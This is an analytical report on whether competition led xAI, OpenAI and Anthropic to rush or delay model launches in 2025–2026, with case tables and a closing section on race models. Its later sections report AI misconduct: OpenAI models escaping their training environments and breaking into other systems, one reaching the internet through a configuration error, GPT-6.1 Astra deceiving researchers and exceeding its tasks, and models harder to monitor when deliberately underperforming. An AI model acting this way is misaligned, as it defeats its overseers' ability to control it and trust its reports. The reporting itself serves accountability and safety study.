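xAI's effort to catch up with its rivals explains part of this record. For most of 2025 its AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI, so late reports and recycled tests are unsurprising. Managers advised some staff not to take holidays in the late spring and early summer, before Grok 4 came out. But nobody has described a test that xAI cancelled to meet the July date, or a rival's launch that determined that date. xAI also chose to have a small safety team, even though it could afford to train one of the world's largest models.

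Musk's preference for fewer restrictions fits xAI's decisions to train Grok on explicit material and to add the instruction about political incorrectness better than lack of time does. Lack of time cannot explain the training, because it took extra work to find staff willing to handle the material and to rewrite xAI's rules. The instruction followed Musk's public complaints, and there is no sign that anyone expected it to attract users.

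The two explanations overlap in the image scandal, because sexual content served both Musk's taste and xAI's need for users. Downloads of Grok rose 72 per cent in the first 19 days of January, compared with the same days in December, and the app climbed into Apple's top ten. Being behind in the market gave xAI a motive, but Google was also behind ChatGPT when it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Market position therefore does not seem to be enough without an owner who minds sexual images less.

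Internal messages could show whether xAI was trying to catch up with competitors or following Musk's preferences. If xAI refused a request for two more weeks of testing because of a competitor's launch, that would suggest it was catching up. If Musk rejected a finished filter, especially after staff told him it wouldn't drive users away, that would suggest preference. The lawsuits may make such messages public. By March 2026, xAI's best model was almost level with the leader on Arena. xAI had loosened its image safeguards while closing that gap, which counts against a lag in model quality as the cause, though it still lagged in users.

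### Case entries

| | Grok 4 | Image editing on X |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | xAI | xAI and X |
| Decision date | Unknown; no later than 9 July 2025 | Unknown; no later than December 2025 |
| Model position | Trailing, but near the front on some tests once Grok 4 was out | Close to the leaders in chat models |
| Market position | Far behind ChatGPT | Far behind ChatGPT |
| Trigger | Unknown; general pressure to catch up | A drive to increase use of Grok, according to insiders; no deadline known |
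| What the firm shortened | Safety reporting: the card came 42 days late; no known cut to testing | No known cut to testing; xAI loosened its rules on sexual content, and managers ignored warnings |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for the late card (xAI's own dates); weak for hurry | Fairly strong for the loosening and its motive (former staff and documents, through one newspaper) |
| Company's reply | An adviser said it had tested for dangerous abilities | Users had circumvented its safeguards, and it acted promptly |

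- Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025: trailing; released above xAI's own limit for dishonesty, but with no known deadline, so not a rushed launch.
- The update behind the posts of 8 July 2025: a change to a running product that xAI evidently did not test well enough; it blamed old instructions and apologised.

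## OpenAI's "code red" for GPT-5.2 and the same-day launches of February 2026

While xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best available model on many comparisons. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Its executives overruled employees who wanted to wait, and they probably brought the date forward because of competition from Google, but there is no evidence that they dropped a safety test. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models on the same day, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI law.

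### Altman's memo

Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on Monday 1 December. *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and was delaying autonomous agents and advertising to make room for it. He also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI must have settled on roughly the second week of December by the date of the memo, 13 days after Gemini 3 came out. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in December.

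Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, denied that the code red had set the date. It "helps with the release of this model", she told reporters, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". According to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), OpenAI had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months, and some business customers had been testing it for "several weeks". If "several" means at least three, those customers had a version by about 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 appeared, which is too soon for OpenAI to have built the model as a reply to Google.

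But a company can bring a launch forward by a week or two without building a new model, most easily when the one being launched is nearly finished. The facts Simo cited are therefore compatible with The Verge's report. She flatly denied the report's claim about the date, and the public has no internal schedule to check her denial against.

The "code red" was probably less dramatic than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several before, whenever it wanted staff to drop lesser tasks and focus on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that earlier ones concerned DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. This one was to last eight weeks and end in late January with another product update. The memo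 is good evidence that Altman was worried about Google, but weaker evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing.

### The employees who asked for a delay

Some employees asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.2 to improve the model, but executives overruled them, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; reposted by the blogger Jonathan Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The executives hoped the release would give OpenAI new momentum, particularly with programmers and businesses.

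This resembles the launch of GPT-4o, when Murati refused her staff more time, but the staff who asked in 2024 were safety teams who had not finished their tests. The Journal did not describe the employees who asked in December 2025 as safety staff, and the reason they gave was the quality of the model. Shipping a slightly worse product to meet a date is a commercial risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said that GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessors.

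One instruction in the memo was relevant to safety. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers users prefer, and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as Arena. Heavy use of these signals had helped make GPT-4o flatter people, and some staff had warned at the time that it could make the model unsafe. Altman thought OpenAI had since dealt with the worst effects. The instruction came too late to shape GPT-5.2 much, because customers already had the model. Any harm would have appeared in later versions, so a longer testing window in December would not have prevented it.

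### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, gives safety results for harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in emails or in software tools' output, false statements, deception and the dangerous abilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Two outside organisations also tested GPT-5.2. Irregular, a security company, found that it solved 83 per cent of one set of challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws. Apollo Research ran what OpenAI called a full evaluation for scheming and sabotage, and thought the model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through such behaviour. Apollo had gained access to GPT-4o only after its release.

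OpenAI used final checkpoints to rate GPT-5.2 in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which answers one of the complaints testers had made about o3. GPT-5.2 succeeded in six of nine simulated attacks on computer networks, one fewer than a coding model OpenAI had released in November, and OpenAI concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" threshold. In biology, OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High, as it had its predecessors, and applied the matching safeguards, so a hurried biology test could hardly have led OpenAI to omit them.

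OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 with some known faults. The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to its automated graders and part to a real decline in handling some requests for illegal help. It could have investigated that decline before the launch, but promised to do so "for future updates". GPT-5.2 Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text, and OpenAI added filters in ChatGPT instead of retraining the model. Of everything in the record, these two cases come closest to showing that OpenAI put the launch date ahead of safety work, although GPT-5.2 Instant still did better on the jailbreak test than the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

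Delaying GPT-5.2 for more testing would also have had a drawback. More than 800 million weekly users would have stayed longer on GPT-5.1, which had scored lower in OpenAI's tests on suicide, mental health and emotional reliance. On the same day, OpenAI postponed its "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 because it was still working out how to tell teenagers from adults. It was evidently willing to miss a public date for one product while keeping the date for another.

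On 24 April 2026, 134 days after the launch, OpenAI added another set of results, on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, especially in tests where a model deliberately performs badly. These results would have been useful in December. Researchers described one of the two test methods only in 2026, so OpenAI cannot have postponed that test, but the other method dates from 2025, and OpenAI might have been able to use it before the launch.

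### How a date can move without shortening a test

A launch schedule usually includes some slack. Suppose a company freezes its model on 20 November, expects to finish its safety tests on 8 December and plans to launch on the 18th, which leaves ten days for customer trials, extra servers and publicity. Moving the launch to the 11th removes a week of that time without shortening the tests. If the tests were due to finish on the 15th, the company would have to cut four days of testing or launch before it had the results.

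An earlier launch date may even help the testers. Employees who want more time to improve a model usually want more post-training, which produces a new version that has to be tested. Refusing them gives testers the final version sooner. When OpenAI overruled employees who wanted more time, it may have given up a better model without taking any time from the testers.

The best evidence of whether OpenAI cut testing short for GPT-5.2 would be the start and end dates of each test alongside the original schedule, but OpenAI published neither. The next best is a comparison of effort between launches. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each hacking challenge with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which launched in February. Both times, it ran 34 of the 40 tasks in a test of attacks on websites and blamed the missing six on technical problems. If OpenAI had trimmed its tests for GPT-5.2, it would probably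 have made fewer attempts than it did for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also matters which version of the model the testers used and whether the people asking for more time were the ones doing the tests.

By these signs, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 appear complete. The comparison does not rule out that OpenAI rushed both launches equally, or that its Safety Advisory Group had little time to read the results, which was the complaint about GPT-4o. On the available evidence, GPT-5.2 does not count as a rushed launch, though it comes closer than o3-mini did because insiders say executives refused a request for a delay.

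### 5 February 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same Thursday. Both were strong at writing software, the business in which the two companies competed most directly. Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* described OpenAI's model as its latest move in an "AI code war" with Anthropic, whose programming tool had become popular with engineers and was supporting its plans to go public.

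As with GPT-4o, the date alone is weak evidence of a rushed launch. If two companies each launch an important model every two months, the chance that they share at least one launch date in a year is about 13 per cent. One of them may have known the other's plans and chosen the same day to compete for headlines. But it would have needed a model that was ready to launch, so changing the date might have used up only the slack in its schedule.

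Anthropic's card is the more candid about time pressure. In a section on how such pressure affects the integrity of evaluations, the *System Card* (2026) acknowledged that staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. This saves time, but an untrustworthy model could use the opportunity to influence its own results. Few developers have admitted so plainly in a safety report that they were short of time, though Anthropic did not blame OpenAI or any other rival.

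The testing was nevertheless extensive. Anthropic tested several versions during training, including some without safeguards, and then the final one. For dangerous abilities, it counted the highest score any version achieved. This makes a short final test less worrying, because an ability found in an earlier version still counts even if the final version scores lower. A separate team criticised the findings before the chief executive and another senior official decided which safeguards the model needed. British and American government institutes also examined the model, as did the testing companies Apollo Research and Andon Labs, although critics complained that outside testers had only days.

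Anthropic's hardest problem was determining whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which would require stricter protections under its safety framework. Anthropic could rule this out automatically only for models that scored below certain thresholds, which Opus 4.6 had roughly reached, so it relied on judgement, including a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job. If one employee in ten had thought so, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about 19 per cent of the time. More time with the same tests would not have solved the problem. Anthropic needed harder tests, which take months to build, and it was releasing models every two or three months.

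After its previous large model, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for each more capable one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the launch. On launch day it said it had already prepared the report, so the people who approved the release may have read it, in which case the delay affected only outsiders. OpenAI had taken 23 days to publish its system card for deep research. Anthropic published a full system card with Opus 4.6, and there is no evidence that it delayed the sabotage report to meet a launch date.

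### The complaint under California's law

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove the obstacles that keep hackers from working on a large scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The model was also OpenAI's first to pass the warning thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. Some of the change was small. The score on attacks against websites rose from 87 to 90 per cent, about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could be chance. A company that wanted to launch quickly could have used that uncertainty to justify keeping the lower rating.

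Because of the rating, OpenAI limited the release but kept the launch date. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, while OpenAI held back full access for software developers, who could have automated its use at scale, and set up a programme for vetted security professionals.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier caught xAI missing its own deadline, said this was not enough. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against the model itself, such as protection against deception or sabotage, when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch. California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and not to mislead people about whether they do. Breaking those commitments could now bring a fine, not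 just criticism. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, put the possible penalty in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only if a model is High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. Its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

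That reply has two weaknesses. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on stand-in tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI had just responded to a similar doubt about hacking with caution, but it treated its doubt about autonomy as a reason to go ahead. It could have quickly rewritten the ambiguous rule before the launch.

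California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no known ruling. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI omitted a required safeguard, which is arguably worse than running a short test. That still would not show that OpenAI was in a hurry, because a company that believes a rule does not apply to it will skip the safeguard with or without a deadline. Nobody has linked the decision to the launch of Opus 4.6.

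### After February

Competition with Anthropic later changed OpenAI's priorities. In 2026 Simo again declared a "code red" in messages to staff, this time to catch up in areas that Anthropic dominated, according to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *High-wire act*. OpenAI moved money and people towards coding tools and business customers. Calcalist's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that senior officials complained that doing everything at once had put the company on the defensive. Neither account mentions OpenAI moving a launch date.

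There is better evidence that the government influenced launch dates. In June, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because federal officials had asked for that, The Information reported. He presented this as the quickest way to a wide release. This suggests that OpenAI still wanted to move fast but no longer controlled its release date. From March to November 2026, rival companies released many models within days of each other, but no insider account like the Journal's on GPT-5.2 ties any of those launches to a rival's plans.

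### Ahead in users, level in models

By 1 December 2025, OpenAI had decided on the release date for GPT-5.2. Its best released model was slightly behind Gemini 3, which had passed it on Arena. On Artificial Analysis' index at the time, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73, while GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 70, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. GPT-5.2 then matched Gemini 3 Pro's score of 73 and took first place on the ARC puzzles.

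OpenAI was far ahead in users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly, a looser measure because it counts people who visit only once a month. ChatGPT's website had about 5.8 billion visits in November, more than four times Gemini's. Kahn and colleagues noted that this was down from 6 billion in October, but October is a day longer, so if its figure was close to 6 billion, daily visits were roughly flat. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

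OpenAI's position with business customers was weaker. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo owns part of Anthropic. OpenAI had also signed contracts for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, which it could pay for only if it kept growing. Someone briefed on its thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman saw a new competitor as something like a pandemic that had to be fought before it spread. Google was in much the same position when it declared its own code red in 2022, with a huge audience and a model that no longer looked the best.

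By February the top firms were tied in model quality. Anthropic led in coding tools, and OpenAI was trying to regain that lead. OpenAI still had many more consumer users.

### Case entries

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Decision date | No later than 1 December 2025 | Unknown; no later than 5 February 2026 | Unknown; no later than 5 February 2026 |
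| Model position | Level or slightly behind | Tied | Tied |
| Market position | Dominant in chatbots; behind Anthropic with businesses, by one disputed estimate | Dominant in chatbots; trailing in coding tools | Leading in coding tools; small among consumers |
| Trigger | Probably Gemini 3, which OpenAI denies | Unknown; general competition in coding | Unknown |
| What the firm shortened | No known cut to testing; executives refused employees time to improve the model | No known cut to testing; allegedly left out a required safeguard | No known cut to testing; the sabotage report came five days after launch |
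| Strength of evidence | Fairly strong for the pressure (Altman's memo); moderate for the refusal (insiders, through one newspaper); none for shorter tests | Moderate for the missing safeguard (OpenAI disputes only whether it was required); none for hurry | Strong for time pressure (Anthropic's own card); none for a rival as the cause |
| Company's reply | The model had been in the works for months, and OpenAI did not rush it | The rule applies only to models with long-range autonomy | It described the time pressure itself |

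- OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026: tied; a staggered release at the government's request, so not a rushed launch.

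## Models that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld in 2026

In most of the cases so far, the company kept its launch date even when someone wanted more time. In 2026 the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also delayed or withheld models. Anthropic kept its most capable models from the general public for about four months, and later postponed training a new one. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice and scrapped a model it had planned to release in October. If a lead lets a company be careful, we should see the effect in these delays.

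### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not offer them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. This account comes from an X post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. On Mythos he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

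The claim is plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in released models that February, but Anthropic's managers could compare Mythos with everything their rivals had on sale. Anthropic waited even though it could not see its rivals' unreleased models, the same uncertainty OpenAI faced in November 2022, when it rushed out ChatGPT because of a rumour.

Amodei made his estimate of the lead eight months later, though, while defending the company's record. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to start with a few partners, since large models take a lot of computing power to run and a company short of chips cannot serve everybody. Nobody has shown that this was the deciding reason. Whatever the motive, the benefit was temporary. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

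### Holds that the government imposed

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The 19-day withdrawal was not voluntary, and it came after the four months that Amodei counted.

Later in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Stan described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

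OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but the request came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice. Neither hold is evidence of how careful the companies would have been without government intervention, but the holds made waiting less damaging commercially, because a company loses fewer customers when the government is also restricting its main rival.

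### OpenAI's two training pauses

In the summer and again in September, OpenAI's models got out of the closed environments where the company trained and tested them. In the first incident, they broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI paused training after each incident.

The summer pause had a second cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security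 rules and monitored the rest.

OpenAI said on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

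OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was for monitoring. Automated monitors now check the models' activity, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The two weeks are over, but OpenAI will need the extra computing power for as long as it keeps the monitors.

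OpenAI's slowdown of Astra may have been only partly voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework required it. OpenAI wrote that framework itself, but California's SB 53 makes such frameworks binding, so continuing as before might have broken the law once OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI still deserves some credit for reaching that conclusion, because it could have said the evidence was too weak.

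Part of the pause also came before the finding about Astra. On 30 July, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman had called the summer incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. So OpenAI was repairing a failure before it was preparing for a more dangerous model. The repairs did not delay Astra for long, and OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra in September.

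The second pause lasted 11 days. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time OpenAI also stopped using its most advanced models internally. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed both training and internal use, after tightening its controls and barring internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). It does not seem to have said how much the September pause cost. Customers would have noticed little, since OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the same month.

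### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

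In 2026 the launch depended on the results of safety tests, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had invited staff to the GPT-4o launch party before the tests had begun. Outside researchers mostly approved of the decision to halt the rollout, in comments the Science Media Centre collected in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed it but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had released too little information to judge how likely the model was to cause harm.

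His comparison also suggests why the decision may have been fairly easy. An assistant that lies about its work and opens apps without permission is a bad product, and its customers would be the first to suffer. Commercial interest and safety therefore favored the same decision, which is not the case when the danger is a weapon used against strangers.

OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and shared first place on Artificial Analysis' index. By 17 November, when Epoch AI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had a successor, so customers waited less than seven weeks beyond the start of October. A company that releases a new version every month or two can cancel one with little loss. OpenAI would have lost more by making the same decision in 2024, when GPT-4 was more than a year old and Google was about to present its own models.

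### Anthropic's decisions in November

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

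*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects, while its current models stay on sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He gave no end date. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

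Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because he thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of the largest lead he thinks likely.

In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, reached a much smaller figure, modelling the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. A large gap between the two figures is to be expected, because other companies keep working and Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks on smaller experiments that improve the later training run. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought it wrong to judge Anthropic by the delay alone, because moving so many researchers to safety work was also a sacrifice. That may be the larger sacrifice, depending on how long they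 stay there.

Amodei's statement is the only evidence outsiders have that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. People can measure a launch delay if the company announced the date in advance, but companies rarely publish their training schedules.

### Delays at other companies

Google, Meta and xAI also released models late, but the public explanations were weak performance or infrastructure problems, as with Meta's postponements of Llama 4. The extra time may have allowed more safety testing, although nobody claimed that it did.

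A company's public explanation for a delay may not be its real reason. A company embarrassed by a weak model might describe the delay as caution, and one with a safety problem might blame its servers. The test results reported for GPT-6.1 Astra make it hard to argue that OpenAI was hiding a weak model. Anthropic's explanation for its November delay is harder to check because the model did not exist yet.

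### The case against Anthropic, and the replies

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, the same month it first had Mythos. Since then, the public has had to rely on management's judgement at the time. Anthropic did later delay a model voluntarily, but a company can reverse a voluntary delay as easily as it announced it.

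The Center for AI Safety cited that change when it organised a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was an adviser to Anthropic's competitor xAI when Grok 4 came out. That is a reason for some caution about the organiser's motives, but hardly about the signatories'.

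A more practical objection is that a company can still use a model it withholds from the public. Between February and June, Anthropic's staff could have worked with Mythos while competitors could not. If the model sped up their research, the company gave up some revenue but kept or even increased its technical advantage. The new 14-day wait is an acknowledgment that internal use matters, but it is short compared with those four months.

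Amodei's defence is what he calls the "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. He accepts that the method works better from first place and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still thinks a general halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In his October reply to Calvin, he conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the criticism better.

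Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, used one of these concessions against Amodei, arguing that if the method also works from second place, Anthropic does not need to be first, and that by trying to be first it encourages others to race. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes faces circumstances that leave it little choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. That seems a fair description of a year that included both Mythos and the export-control order.

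Altman's position moved in a similar direction. After the summer incident he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust. He later wrote on X that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." The proposal has no fixed ceiling, since the limits would evolve. But OpenAI had by then cancelled a finished model for failing a safety standard, which is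 better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

### Two firms at the front

OpenAI and Anthropic held the top places throughout these decisions and stayed close to each other, with Anthropic slightly ahead by November. Evidently, a company can wait to release a model even when a rival is level with it.

Trailing companies announced no comparable delays, but that does not show that a lead lets a company be more cautious. Only the strongest models are likely to reach a new level of danger, so the leading companies had models to hold back and the others mostly did not. A company has much less reason to withhold a new model that can do no more than one already on sale.

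OpenAI's pauses followed security failures and the August finding on Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly in tests. A company further behind might have done the same. Only Anthropic acted without a failure to respond to, first over Mythos, when by Amodei's account it was several months ahead, and again in November, when it was narrowly in front. Both decisions fit the idea that a lead gives a company time to delay, but Anthropic has an unusual view of its purpose, so it is impossible to tell whether its lead or its character explains them. Its open-ended pause on releases may be a better test, because Anthropic will have to choose between keeping its customers and continuing the pause if a rival takes a clear lead before the filters are ready.

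### Case entries

These entries record delays, so "what the firm delayed" replaces "what the firm shortened".

| | Mythos | Pretraining and releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Decision date | About February 2026 | No later than 30 November 2026 |
| Model position | Tied among released models; months ahead with Mythos, by Amodei's account | Narrowly ahead |
| Market position | Leading in coding tools; small among consumers | Leading in coding tools; small among consumers |
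| Trigger | The model's ability to help with cyberattacks | A higher standard for security and alignment, and misuse filters that needed work; no incident, according to Amodei |
| What the firm delayed | General release, by about four months | Pretraining, by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models, with no end date |
| What continued | Use by cyber-defence partners; probably internal use | Sale of current models; smaller-scale research |
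| Cost claimed | A large part of a lead of several months | A "very substantial" delay; more than 100 staff moved to safety work |
| Strength of evidence | Fairly strong for the delay; moderate for safety as the only reason | Company's word for the original schedule |

| | Summer pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Decision date | Late July to August 2026 | September 2026 | No later than 28 September 2026 |
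| Model position | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Market position | Dominant in chatbots; behind Anthropic in coding tools | Same | Same |
| Trigger | A security incident, then signs that Astra might be Critical | A second incident | Failed safety tests |
| What the firm delayed | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, by two weeks; its largest run for longer | Training and internal use of its most advanced models, by 11 days | The model's release, permanently |
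| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Customer products | Sale of GPT-6 Astra; work on a successor |
| Cost claimed | "Great cost", and monitoring at about 20% of the computing power monitored | None known | None known |
| Strength of evidence | Strong (company's own documents) | Strong for the pause | Strong for the cancellation; moderate for the details of the tests |

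- Anthropic's two most advanced models, 12 June to 1 July 2026: withdrawn under a government export-control order, so not voluntary restraint.

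## What race models, a laboratory experiment and safety scorecards say about who hurries

Reporting alone cannot settle whether a lead makes a company careful, because nobody can rerun 2026 with a different company in front. But game theorists and experimenters can set up a simplified race, change the size of the lead or the danger, and work out what competitors should do or watch what volunteers do.

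### How a lead buys safety

The best-known model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a fixed capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the other teams never finish.

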